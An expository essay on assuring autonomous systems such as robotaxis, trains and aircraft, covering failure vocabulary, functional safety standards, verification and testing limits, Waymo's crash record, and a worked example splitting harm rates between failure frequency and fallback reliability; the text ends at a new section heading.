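# Correct functioning and safe failure in the assurance of autonomous systems

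## Correct functioning, failure and the vocabulary of safe failure

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without continuous human control, such as a driverless train, robotaxi, inspection drone or software agent. Assurance means establishing, with reasons that other people can check, that such a system is safe enough to use. An engineer can show that the system does what it should, or that harm stays limited when it does not, and most projects need some of both. Certification is narrower than assurance. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) defines it as an independent body's determination that a system complies with the regulations, which makes it more a legal assessment than a scientific one.

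Engineers often set out their reasons in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe its structure in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Claims state properties of the system or its surroundings. Evidence, such as a measurement or an experiment, justifies the lowest claims, and the argument builds from these, step by step, to one significant claim at the top. Much of the value of a safety case is that a critic can challenge a particular step.

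### From fault to harm

A fault is a defect or abnormal condition, such as a cracked solder joint, a wrong line of code or a gap in the data used to train a neural network. It can lie dormant for years. When the system encounters it, the fault produces an error, which is a wrong value or state inside the system. If the error causes the system's behaviour to depart from what is required, the system has failed. A failure does damage only if someone or something is exposed to it. Engineers call a failure hazardous if it can lead to harm unless something intervenes.

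The running example is an invented driverless taxi, and all its figures are illustrative. It drives along a city street at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres per second. A connector behind its forward radar has corroded, which is the fault. When the connector drops out, the software keeps using the last distance it received, which is the error. The taxi then holds its speed towards a stopped van for half a second, which is the failure, and covers 7 metres. Hard braking on a dry road takes roughly another 14 metres, so if the van was 40 metres away when the radar dropped out, the taxi stops in time and the passengers feel only a jolt, but at 18 metres it hits the van.

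Engineers can interrupt this chain at any point, and the two halves of assurance correspond roughly to where they try to do so. Functional correctness means the system does what its specification requires under the conditions the specification assumes. Failure management covers everything that limits harm once the system has stopped functioning correctly: detection, fallback, degraded operation and recovery.

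Correctness is always relative to a document, and Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish requirements from specifications. Requirements state what the system must bring about in the world, and specifications state how the system will behave in order to do so. Engineers must first validate the requirements by showing that a system that met them would be safe in its assumed environment. They then verify that the specification satisfies the requirements, that the implementation satisfies the specification, and that anything extra in the implementation, such as the unused parts of a software library, does no harm. A layer can correctly satisfy the one above it even when that one is wrong. Suppose the taxi's specification tells it to brake for every object that its camera software classes as a pedestrian. The code may do exactly that, and the taxi may still fail its requirement by driving at a man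 whom the software has classed as a signpost.

The corroded connector can illustrate most of the vocabulary of failure management. Suppose the taxi has a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether the system, its inputs and its surroundings are within stated limits. The monitor compares radar with camera and finds that they disagree. Control then passes to a fallback, the controller, procedure or person that takes over when normal operation cannot continue. The fallback might keep the taxi moving in a degraded mode, such as at 20 km/h, or bring it to a minimal risk condition, the industry's term for a stable stopped state. A distant employee might give remote assistance, which is advice or confirmation to a vehicle that still drives itself. Runtime assurance is an architecture based on the same idea, in which a trusted monitor replaces an unverified controller with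 a verified one before safety is lost. Engineers test these mechanisms with fault injection, in which they deliberately cause a fault, such as by unplugging the radar, and observe how the system responds.

Comparing radar with camera helps only if the two sensors do not go wrong together. If one power supply feeds both, its loss leads to a common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables several supposedly independent parts, or many vehicles, at once. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a mass stranding of robotaxis in San Francisco that observers attributed to a concert crowd overloading the mobile phone network. The vehicles stopped on a street away from the concert.

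### What a machine does after a fault

On a train with air brakes, pressure in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off. If the pipe splits or a carriage comes uncoupled, the pressure falls and a reservoir of air on each carriage applies the brakes, without a computer having to detect the fault. This is the classic fail-safe design, in which a failure puts the system into a state where harm is unlikely. It works because a stationary train is reasonably safe, with signals to hold back the train behind it.

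A fail-silent component stops producing output when it cannot produce correct output. A control unit can do this by running the same calculation on two processors and cutting its output whenever the results differ. Silence is easier to handle than a plausible wrong number, but it is safe only where something else can take over or no action is needed. A taxi travelling at 50 km/h, for example, loses its steering if the steering computer goes silent and has no backup.

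Fault tolerance is a system's ability to prevent a fault from causing any external failure. For example, if one disk in a file server with mirrored disks stops working, the other supplies the data and users notice nothing.

An aircraft in flight cannot stop when something fails. The rules for commercial aeroplanes, which Bloomfield and Rushby quote, define a catastrophic failure condition as one that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing". The safe state is on a runway, which may be hours away, so essential functions must be fail-operational, meaning that the system keeps performing them after a failure, at least for a limited time. Some aircraft therefore carry three identical navigation units. If one unit's output differs from that of the other two, the system drops that unit and continues with the others. If the outputs of the remaining two then differ, the system can detect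 a fault but cannot identify the faulty unit, so it switches itself off.

Degraded operation lies between normal operation and shutdown. For example, many traffic-light controllers contain a unit that detects conflicting signals, such as green in all directions, and sets the whole junction flashing. Drivers then work out who goes first, so traffic still moves, but more slowly than usual. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on an international research workshop, counts such reduced service as part of robustness, whether the trigger is a fault in the machine or incorrect input from a changed environment.

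These terms apply to parts and functions as often as to whole machines, and several can apply to one vehicle. The taxi is closer to the train than to the aircraft because it can stop within seconds. But its steering and brakes must keep working until it stops, so they have to be fail-operational for that time, even if the service as a whole only has to end safely.

Stopping is not always harmless either. The taxi might stop on a level crossing or across the gates of a fire station. Koopman and Widen cite at least 55 reports from San Francisco's emergency responders of robotaxis interfering with their work, and later 74 from the fire department. Often the vehicle had not driven dangerously and might only have immobilised itself to avoid a crash. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents injured a person, but they delayed emergency responders. A fail-safe design focused only on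 the vehicle and its passengers will not account for such delays.

### Harm from malfunction and harm from working as designed

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on automatic protection working correctly or failing in a predictable way. Its parent standard, IEC 61508, covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems across all industries. *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* (2019) describes it as the template for many narrower standards, of which ISO 26262, for road vehicles, is among the best known. Under IEC 61508, engineers identify the safety functions the equipment needs, work out how much risk each one must remove, and assign each function a safety integrity level. A higher level requires a lower probability of dangerous failure and stricter discipline in development.

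ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, which is a failure or unintended behaviour measured against the design intent. Koopman and Widen point out that the standard therefore contains an implicit assumption that a system which perfectly implements its design intent will be safe.

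That assumption can be false. One manufacturer programmed its driving automation to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, which is illegal. The cars did what their designers intended, but the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, treated this as a safety defect and dealt with it through a recall. A radar in perfect order can also miss a cyclist, because not every pulse produces a return, some objects stand behind others, and noise makes any internal picture of the street uncertain.

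ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers such cases, in which a system works as designed but causes harm because it is not good enough. The standard calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. Either the specification left something out, or the technology cannot do what the specification requires. The weakness stays hidden until a triggering condition exposes it, which for the taxi might be a low winter sun behind a woman in a pale coat. Developers use analysis and repeated trials to search for hazardous scenarios that nobody has yet thought of, and so shrink that unknown set until the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable. Koopman and Widen point to a presumption here too, that developers can make the specification complete enough before the vehicles go into service.

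ISO 21448 also uses the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to operate. The taxi's domain might be the streets of one city, in daylight or at night under street lighting, without snow. A third standard, UL 4600, is specific to autonomous vehicles and covers more of what can go wrong. It counts damage to property, animals and the environment as losses, along with injury to people, and it addresses the risk of the whole vehicle, whereas automotive practice under ISO 26262 tends to deal with hazards one at a time. The author of the safety case must define "safe" and then show that the vehicle meets that definition, so a regulator has to judge the definition as well as the argument.

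These standards all address failure. Conventional safety engineering is largely the study of how things go wrong, so treating correct functioning and failure management as rival schools misrepresents it. The two are also hard to separate in practice, because protection against failure is itself a function that has to work. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of fire. If designers cannot remove every source of ignition and fuel, they add a suppression system, and its possible failure becomes a new hazard. Similarly, the taxi's fallback controller needs a specification, tests and evidence of correctness, because a safety case shows very little by merely recording that the controller exists.

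Conventional practice typically considers failures in which a component malfunctions or a program contains a defect, and a person is on hand to deal with the consequences. ISO 26262 takes that person into account by grading each hazard on controllability (whether someone can still avert the harm) as well as on severity and exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters). A fault that makes a car surge forward slightly gets a milder grade if an ordinary driver can brake against it.

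### What autonomy changes

The taxi has no driver to brake. Koopman and Widen call the controllability rating potentially problematic for uncrewed vehicles, which seems an understatement. An assessor who cannot give credit for a driver must either demand more of the equipment or give the credit to an automatic fallback, which then needs the scrutiny that the driver never got. Drivers and pilots also kept the machine within its limits, a job that older safety cases left largely unstated. A pilot, for example, is supposed to stay out of extreme weather. Without a human operator, the system has to refuse a trip that would leave its operational design domain, and it needs an acceptably safe response when snowfall or a burst water main suddenly forces it out of that domain.

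The difficulty comes from the environment and the task as well as from the absence of a human. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the Docklands Light Railway in London as an example of a safety-critical autonomous system that has long run successfully. Barriers keep people off its tracks and signals control its traffic, so its engineers could describe most of the conditions its trains would meet. Engineers cannot describe a city street as fully, because it changes constantly and much of it is out of sight. The driving task is also hard to define. A person told to drive from York to London fills in the details that the instruction omits, but for an autonomous car somebody has to decide those details beforehand or leave them to the machine.

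Machine learning makes this harder still. Developers train a neural network on examples and hope that it will work equally well on similar ones. The network may have millions or billions of numerical weights, and no one can tell from them why it behaves as it does. McDermid and colleagues divide the work of an autonomous system into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, which helps show where learned components go wrong. The taxi's sensors may deliver accurate data, and its decision software may choose well for the scene it receives, but the learned component between them may have misinterpreted the data. Farrell and colleagues mention a system that mistakes a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus for a pedestrian crossing the road. Koopman and Widen recount an incident in which a robotaxi drove into a long articulated bus it was following. Its software had detected both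 halves of the bus but tracked the front half and disregarded the rear.

No part had broken in that collision in the way a connector breaks. A learned component can fail without breaking, which makes its failures harder to manage. A dead radar is easy to detect because it stops sending data, but a network that has misread the street returns an output of the same form as a correct one, so a monitor that looks for broken parts will find nothing. The seriousness of the mistake also varies with the circumstances. Farrell and colleagues observe that reading a give-way sign as a stop sign may matter far less than reading it as a 30 mph limit, although a simple error count treats both as one misclassified sign.

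Bloomfield and Rushby see two possible responses. Developers can try to establish that the learned component is itself trustworthy by analysing, testing and restricting it, or they can withhold trust and surround it with simpler guards whose behaviour engineers understand almost completely. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the second approach, which they call the dependability perspective. It already appears in official guidance. ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI, includes conventional safety functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe. But a guard for the taxi needs to locate other road users, which it can hardly do without learned perception of its own. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and conclude that self-driving cars need a mixture of the two approaches. Managing failure therefore cannot fully replace correctness, because at least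 one of the components that limit harm must also perceive the street correctly.

### The claim that assurance neglects failure

Some sources claim that the assurance of autonomous systems focuses too much on correct functioning and too little on failure, but they do not all mean the same thing by this.

The project request for the engineering society IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017) warned that systems that keep operating after a malfunction can harm users, society and the environment. It called for clear technical criteria for ending a compromised operation safely and stated that no standard or project of similar scope existed. IEEE (2024) has since published the standard as IEEE 7009. The request is good evidence that no dedicated standard for failing safely existed at the time. It is weaker evidence that safe failure was generally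 neglected, because people who propose a new standard have an incentive to stress the gap it would fill, and IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 already dealt with malfunctions. A later account of the project, *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021), describes a need more specific to autonomy. Besides wear and environmental stress, it lists the system's own inadequate models of its environment as a cause of failures that designers must find ways to cope with.

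Koopman and Widen want the word "safety" also to cover what a vehicle does outside its domain and the harm it does to others by stopping. In their worst example, a robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi braked hard and stopped, then lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over to the side of the road, dragging the injured person underneath. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but here it caused further harm. Such incidents show that a poor response to failure can hurt people, but they are not enough to establish how developers divide their effort, since nobody publishes a list of the failures that a fallback handled well.

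The research agenda of Farrell and colleagues gives the claim some indirect support. Most of its roadmap concerns specification, verification and the combination of evidence. Its goals for twenty years or more from now include systems that check their own behaviour as they run, and adapt or fail safely when it deviates. However, the workshop behind the agenda brought together specialists in formal verification and in software agents, so an emphasis on verification is unsurprising. Several of the agenda's case studies also count against the claim, including a mine-inspection drone that must retrace its path and land when it loses its signal, and a nuclear inspection robot with a physically separate safety system.

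McDermid and colleagues' method for building a safety case is a more direct counterexample. One of its eight phases deals with hazardous failures, including misclassifications by learned components, and another deals with operation outside the intended domain. Anyone who follows the method therefore has to address failure, but this does not show whether many developers follow it or anything like it.

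The claim could mean two things, and it is easier to test if they are separated. The first is that developers and regulators spend too small a share of their effort on failure. That share is hard to measure, and it is even harder to judge whether it is too small, because no one knows what the right share would be. The second is that the evidence for how a system responds to failure is usually weaker than the evidence for its normal operation. This can be checked against actual safety cases, test programmes and approval rules, and the answer may differ between aircraft and cars.

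## Judging what evidence of correct functioning can show

To show that a system functions correctly, engineers can prove theorems about it, test it in simulation, or operate it and count its failures. These methods support different claims. An assessor has to notice when a safety case uses a result about a model, a list of scenarios or an earlier version of the software as if it were about the system now in use.

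### Proof, model checking and neural networks

In formal verification, engineers write a requirement in a logical language and show mathematically that a description of the system satisfies it. They can build a chain of deductions with a theorem prover, or use a model checker to explore every state the description can reach. If a state violates the requirement, the model checker returns the sequence of steps that led to it.

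The taxi's mode logic would suit a model checker. Suppose it has four modes (normal, degraded, stopping and stopped), and the taxi must begin to stop within 0.2 seconds of losing its radar. Model checking covers every order of events, including one in which the camera fails while the software is still changing modes, whereas testers would try only some. The drawback is that the number of states doubles with every yes-or-no variable, so thirty such variables give more than a billion. Farrell and colleagues describe a project that used model checking on the Care-O-bot, a domestic robot in a sensor-equipped house at the University of Hertfordshire. Groups of high-level rules control the robot's movement, speech and lights, and the researchers checked properties of that decision-making.

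A proof about an autonomous system applies to a model of that system, under the model's assumptions. For example, a proof that an autonomous taxi stops within 14 metres from 50 km/h assumes dry-road braking of about 7 metres per second squared. On wet leaves, braking might fall to 4 metres per second squared, and the taxi would need 24 metres. The proof is still valid, but its model no longer matches the taxi. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, regard this mismatch as a more fundamental problem than mistakes in the proofs themselves. Engineers in other fields allow for it with a design margin, for instance by making a beam stronger than the calculation requires. Software rarely has an identifiable stress to leave a margin for, because it fails on particular combinations of events.

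The method has improved since then, but the evidence about how well it works has not improved as much. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. The requirement can also be too vague to prove. According to *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, nobody in 2020 could turn written standards into formal specifications that tools can check. For example, an engineer cannot prove that a vehicle drives with due care until somebody defines due care in metres and seconds.

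One of Farrell and colleagues' case studies showed such a gap between model and machine. A team verified a robotic arm that grasps space debris against 20 requirements, such as avoiding collisions and choosing the best grasping point. The team proved some properties in advance and also attached runtime monitors, which detected the faults that the team injected. However, trials on a physical testbed showed that some requirements that had looked satisfied in simulation ran into hardware limits.

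Neural-network verification extends proof to learned components, usually to prove local robustness. An engineer takes an image that the network classifies correctly, say a photograph of a pedestrian, and defines a neighbourhood around it, such as all images whose pixels each differ from the original by at most 1% in brightness. A program then calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that each unit of the network can take over the whole neighbourhood. If these ranges guarantee that "pedestrian" scores highest, no image in the neighbourhood can change the answer. If the ranges are too loose to decide, the program splits the problem into cases and tries again, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of units. A large network may be easier to verify over a tiny neighbourhood than a small network over a wide one, so the size of a verified network means little without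 the size of the neighbourhood.

Engineers have applied the technique to real robots. Farrell and colleagues include an underwater vehicle that follows cables and pipes. Engineers verified the networks that identify objects in its sonar images, along with parts of the closed loop of sensing and control. For the taxi, a robustness proof would rule out some mistakes on images close to those the developers already have. It could not establish that the taxi recognises pedestrians, because nobody can formally define what all images of pedestrians have in common, which is why developers train a network for this task.

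### Simulation and scenario tests

A scenario test puts the system into a described situation and checks what it does. *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads* (Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir, 2019) explains how Pegasus, a project backed by the German government, builds such tests. A scenario is first written in ordinary language, for instance "a cyclist pulls out from behind a parked van". Engineers then choose the variables that matter, such as the cyclist's speed and the width of the gap, and give each a range. Fixing every variable at one value produces a runnable test. Six variables with ten values each would give a million tests, which is feasible on computers but not on a test track.

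Developers can rerun the whole collection of scenarios after every software change to check whether a repair has broken something else, and can vary the scenarios at random to look for new failures. Koopman and colleagues add that avoiding a collision is not a sufficient criterion, and that the tests also need to check compliance with traffic law and driving codes. For example, a taxi could avoid hitting a cyclist by driving onto the pavement.

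A pass shows that this version of the software handled these situations as the simulator rendered them. If the simulator gives the radar a clean echo from every wet surface, a million passes in simulated rain are poor evidence about real rain. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that doubt then shifts to the test harness (the equipment that feeds the system its inputs) and the oracle (the means of deciding whether the response was right). A flaw in either can spoil every run in the same way, so more runs do not help.

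Developers can legitimately count simulated hours as hours on the road only if each situation comes up in the simulator about as often as it does on the road. They can measure how often common situations occur, but they usually have to guess the frequency of rare ones, which matter most here.

Agreement between the methods is stronger evidence than a longer run of any one, because they have different weaknesses. Researchers working on BERT 2, a robot in Bristol that helps a person assemble a table, combined formal verification with simulation-based testing. The robot should hand over a table leg only when the person's gaze, hand position and grip are right. A mistake in the formal model of the human may show up when a simulated human behaves differently.

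### What event-free hours show

Driving the taxi on real streets removes the doubt about the simulator, but the number of hours driven severely limits what a clean record can show statistically. Suppose that harmful events happen at random, at a constant rate of r per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is then e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn = ln 20, or almost exactly 3. So n hours without an event bound the rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence, meaning that if the true rate were higher, a clean record of this length would occur less than one time in twenty.

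Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did the same calculation in miles. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a failure and C is the desired confidence, the number of failure-free miles needed is n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this would require driving 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, the distance falls to about 64 million miles.

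Showing that autonomous cars are safe takes the fewest miles if no one dies during the test. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, during which the cars would be involved in about 96 deaths. The same fleet would need some 400 years to drive that far. Injury rates take fewer miles to test because human drivers cause injuries much more often than deaths. Since the human rate is 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' rate is no higher.

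Littlewood and Strigini instead ask what a period without failure predicts about future operation. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they derive t₀/(t₀ + t) as the probability that a system will run for another t hours without failing after t₀ hours without failure. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. Its chance of survival stays at 95% or higher for only about the next 53 hours.

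Some aviation reliability requirements are too strict to verify by testing in practice. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement that a system fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement has a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies on test, engineers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Repairing faults as they are found does not make the method practical. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the debugging record of an experimental program and extended it until the predicted failure rate was low enough. Reaching that rate would require removing 23 bugs, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

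Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Early testing reveals the faults that cause frequent failures, leaving those that rarely cause one.

All these results assume that testing is the only evidence. Aircraft software flies, with a good safety record, because its developers have other reasons for confidence. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers are already 95% confident, from disciplined development and verification, that a system contains no dangerous faults, then n hours without failure can support a prediction of about 10n more failure-free hours. The prediction need not cover the fleet's whole life at once. Ten thousand hours of testing might justify the first year's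 100,000 hours of service, and that year's experience then helps to justify the next. The difficulty for the taxi is reaching the initial 95%, which comes from understanding why the software works. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that systems built on machine learning may not justify that confidence.

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that where they can, those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini likewise reject the fixed numerical limits that later writers attributed to them. The reliability an engineer can claim depends on the system, the required confidence and the budget for testing.

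### The robotaxi record

Robotaxis have now driven roughly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By Waymo's own figures, its vehicles were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and in 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death.

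This does not yet settle the question of deaths. The 275 million miles had to include no deaths, and *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a fatal crash in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell and was hit by another car. The robotaxi may have done nothing wrong, but the death still counts, because the human death rate also includes people killed by somebody else's mistake. One death raises the distance needed for the same bound from 275 million to about 435 million miles. The human death rate is also a poor match for Waymo's driving, since it covers every kind of American road and vehicle. Clubic notes that Waymo has not driven enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

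The injury crash counts are large enough to rule out luck. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* (2026) gives Waymo's rate as 0.42 injury crashes per million kilometres, against 2.34 for human drivers. Over the whole distance, that is roughly 180 crashes, compared with just over 1,000 at the human rate. The figures for serious crashes imply about 3, compared with 58 at the human rate. Three is a small count, but the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval is just under nine, still far below 58.

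The remaining doubt concerns the human benchmark, which Waymo built itself. The company starts from police reports in the areas where it operates, adjusts for location and road type, leaves out freeways and adds 32% for unreported injury crashes. It cannot correct for some factors, such as the time of day, and its cities have almost no snow. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes many old ones, so the results may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking.

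An outside study with a smaller sample found a result in the same direction. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, examined about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure, but in Austin the robotaxis crashed 4% more often than people did. The institute's president also said that current data collection was not good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion.

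The record is therefore good evidence that these vehicles, on these streets, have injured fewer people than human drivers would have. Using it to predict the future also requires assuming that the system and the way it is used stay the same, as Strigini says in a mailing-list message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo's miles go back to 2019 and cover more than one version of the software. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, argues that every change of equipment, software or operating area can make past data less predictive. Koopman and colleagues took the strictest view in 2019, that repairing a failure creates a new build whose testing has to start again. That seems too strict for a small repair that engineers understand well, but it is about right for a retrained perception network, because a change meant to improve its response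 to one kind of scene can alter its response to others.

Koopman also warns that an average can hide a concentration of harm. He imagines a country where driverless cars cut road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings near schools. Hardly anyone would call those cars safe, despite the much lower total.

Assessors also cannot distinguish correct functioning from safe failure using crash counts and mileage alone. Crash counts measure the outcome after any intervention by the automatic fallback, remote staff or other drivers, so a low count could come from a vehicle that rarely fails or from one that fails often and recovers well.

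### The case for failure management

These limits lead to an argument for putting more effort into failure management, though some of its steps are stronger than others. The argument is that specifications of open environments are incomplete and tests cannot exclude rare failures, so failures will occur, and a good response limits the harm they do.

It is hard to dispute that a specification for driving on city streets will be incomplete, because objects, weather, lighting, sensor faults and human behaviour combine in more ways than anyone can record. Koopman and colleagues call the discovery of requirements for driverless vehicles a "huge and necessarily incomplete task", and they regard road testing chiefly as a way to find missing requirements. The case for inevitable incompleteness is much weaker where engineers control the surroundings, as on the fenced track of the Docklands Light Railway.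 Incompleteness can also be harmless, because a general rule can cover cases that nobody listed. A taxi that never drives faster than it can stop within the stretch of road it sees to be clear needs no special rule for a wardrobe that has fallen off a lorry. However, the taxi must still see the wardrobe, so much of the incompleteness remains in the specification of perception, where completeness is least likely.

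The claim about tests follows from the 3/n bound when the tolerable failure rate is very low and testing is the only evidence. It is weaker when engineers have good prior reasons for confidence. It also depends on how often the system has to act. Butler and Finelli show that a system receiving ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to meet their aircraft requirement, whereas one that receives one input a day, and can process each test input in a tenth of a second, would need about 16 months. They caution that real-time control systems are not this slow. Some protective systems are, because they act only when something else has gone wrong.

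Being unable to rule out failures does not strictly mean that they will occur, since a program may contain no dangerous faults even though nobody can demonstrate it. But expecting failures is reasonable when systems are used for long enough and in large enough numbers. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation for a critical aircraft system that fails only once in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. For robotaxis the inference is hardly needed, because vehicles have already stranded themselves in groups and driven into a bus. Federal records also list 797 crashes involving Waymo vehicles in six months, as Infobae reports, but this count is a poor measure of failures because it includes any physical contact with a vehicle, person or object, and someone else probably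 caused many of those contacts.

A good response limits harm only if something detects the failure, enough time remains to act, and the system can reach a safer state. The taxi that loses its radar avoids the stopped van only if the van is far enough ahead. A response can also add to the injury, as it did when the robotaxi in San Francisco pulled over with a pedestrian underneath. The premise that a good response limits harm therefore needs evidence for each kind of failure and should not be assumed for a vehicle as a whole.

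Sceptics can also apply the same argument to monitors and fallbacks, which must themselves work correctly. If correctness is so hard to show, adding more components that need it looks like a poor remedy.

A safe-failure response can be easier to assure than the whole system, partly because it has an easier job. An autonomous taxi's normal driving system must handle every junction in the city, while its fallback may only have to brake smoothly in its lane. The response can also be useful while being far less reliable than the whole system, since a response that fails once in 100 times still cuts the harm from hazardous failures to a hundredth. Engineers can demonstrate a failure rate of that size by testing the response repeatedly, without waiting years for it to be needed.

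Correlation is the more serious part of the objection. The normal system and the fallback may fail together far more often than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Butler and Finelli give the example of two versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The true figure might be once in 10 million, and a test lasting a century would probably not reveal the difference. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program and the researchers ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the next is more likely to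 fail too. For example, low sun that blinds the taxi's main camera may also blind a fallback that relies on another camera.

A very simple guard can avoid this problem. Littlewood and Strigini suggest in their later paper that good development practice is really evidence for the probability that a component contains no faults at all. If engineers are 99% confident that a small braking monitor is perfect in this sense, the difficulty of the scene does not matter, because a perfect monitor is right in every scene. This reasoning does not extend to a fallback that needs learned perception, because nobody expects learned perception to be perfect.

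The argument thus supports failure management, including runtime assurance, as an addition to correctness and gives no licence to neglect correctness itself.

### Dividing the harm rate in two

A simple product shows what correctness and failure management each contribute:

harm rate = hazardous failure rate × probability that the response fails

The probability here is the conditional probability that the response fails in the circumstances in which hazardous failures actually happen. It already includes any correlation between the two kinds of failure, so the equation does not assume that they are independent.

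Suppose the operator of the invented taxi wants to show that it causes at most one harmful event per million hours. To show this directly, the operator would need about 3 million hours without harm, according to the 3/n rule. A fleet of 100 taxis, each driving 20 hours a day, would take a little over four years to reach that total. All the figures are illustrative.

Alternatively, the operator can show that hazardous failures happen at most once in 10,000 hours and that the response succeeds at least 99% of the time. Hazardous failures that the response doesn't handle would then happen at most once in a million hours, the same bound as before. Showing the failure rate takes about 30,000 hours without a hazardous failure, or 15 days for the same fleet. To test the response, the engineers inject failures and count successes. If the true success rate were 99%, the probability of k successes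 in a row would be 0.99^k, which first drops below 5% at k = 299. So 299 injected failures, all handled successfully, support the claim with 95% confidence.

Other divisions of the same target are possible, each with 95% confidence in each part:

| Hazardous failures, at most | Response fails, at most | Event-free hours needed | Successful injections needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per million hours | no credit taken | 3,000,000 | none |
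| 1 per 100,000 hours | 10% | 300,000 | 29 |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 1% | 30,000 | 299 |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 0.1% | 3,000 | 2,995 |

Each tenfold reduction in hours requires about ten times as many injections. This is worthwhile as long as an injection takes minutes, but each step down the table also makes the case depend more on the response, where the statistical assumptions are more fragile.

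The least serious catch is that combining the two bounds lowers confidence. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the operator can be only about 90% confident that both are right (0.95 × 0.95 is just over 0.90). Confidence in the resulting limit on the harm rate may be higher, because one part can be worse than claimed while the other is enough better to compensate. An operator who wants 95% confidence in the pair can require 97.5% for each, which raises the requirement to about 37,000 hours and 368 injections.

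Hazardous failures are harder to count than crashes. If the taxi classifies a man at the kerb as a signpost and he happens to stay where he is, no alarm sounds, but the failure was still hazardous. The 30,000 hours can be counted as event-free only if somebody has compared what the taxi perceived with what was there, because searching the log for emergency stops would miss such failures. The equation also leaves out harm from needless responses, such as a sudden stop for a shadow when a motorcyclist is close behind.

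The injected failures must represent the real ones in kind, proportion and circumstances. If engineers unplug the radar 299 times on a dry afternoon, they learn only how the taxi handles a missing radar in dry weather. If most real failures are misread scenes in heavy rain, the 99% figure does not apply to them. The formula assumes that the injected failures are representative, and choosing them well is a separate problem.

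Testers cannot inject failures that nobody has thought of, and even a small share of such failures can raise the harm rate well above the claimed one. Suppose the response handles 99% of the known kinds, but one hazardous failure in 100 is of an unknown kind that it always mishandles. The response then fails about 2% of the time, and the harm rate is double the claimed one. If one failure in ten were of an unknown kind, the harm rate would be about eleven times the claimed one, and all 299 injections would still have succeeded.

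## Identifying failures and choosing a safe state for each

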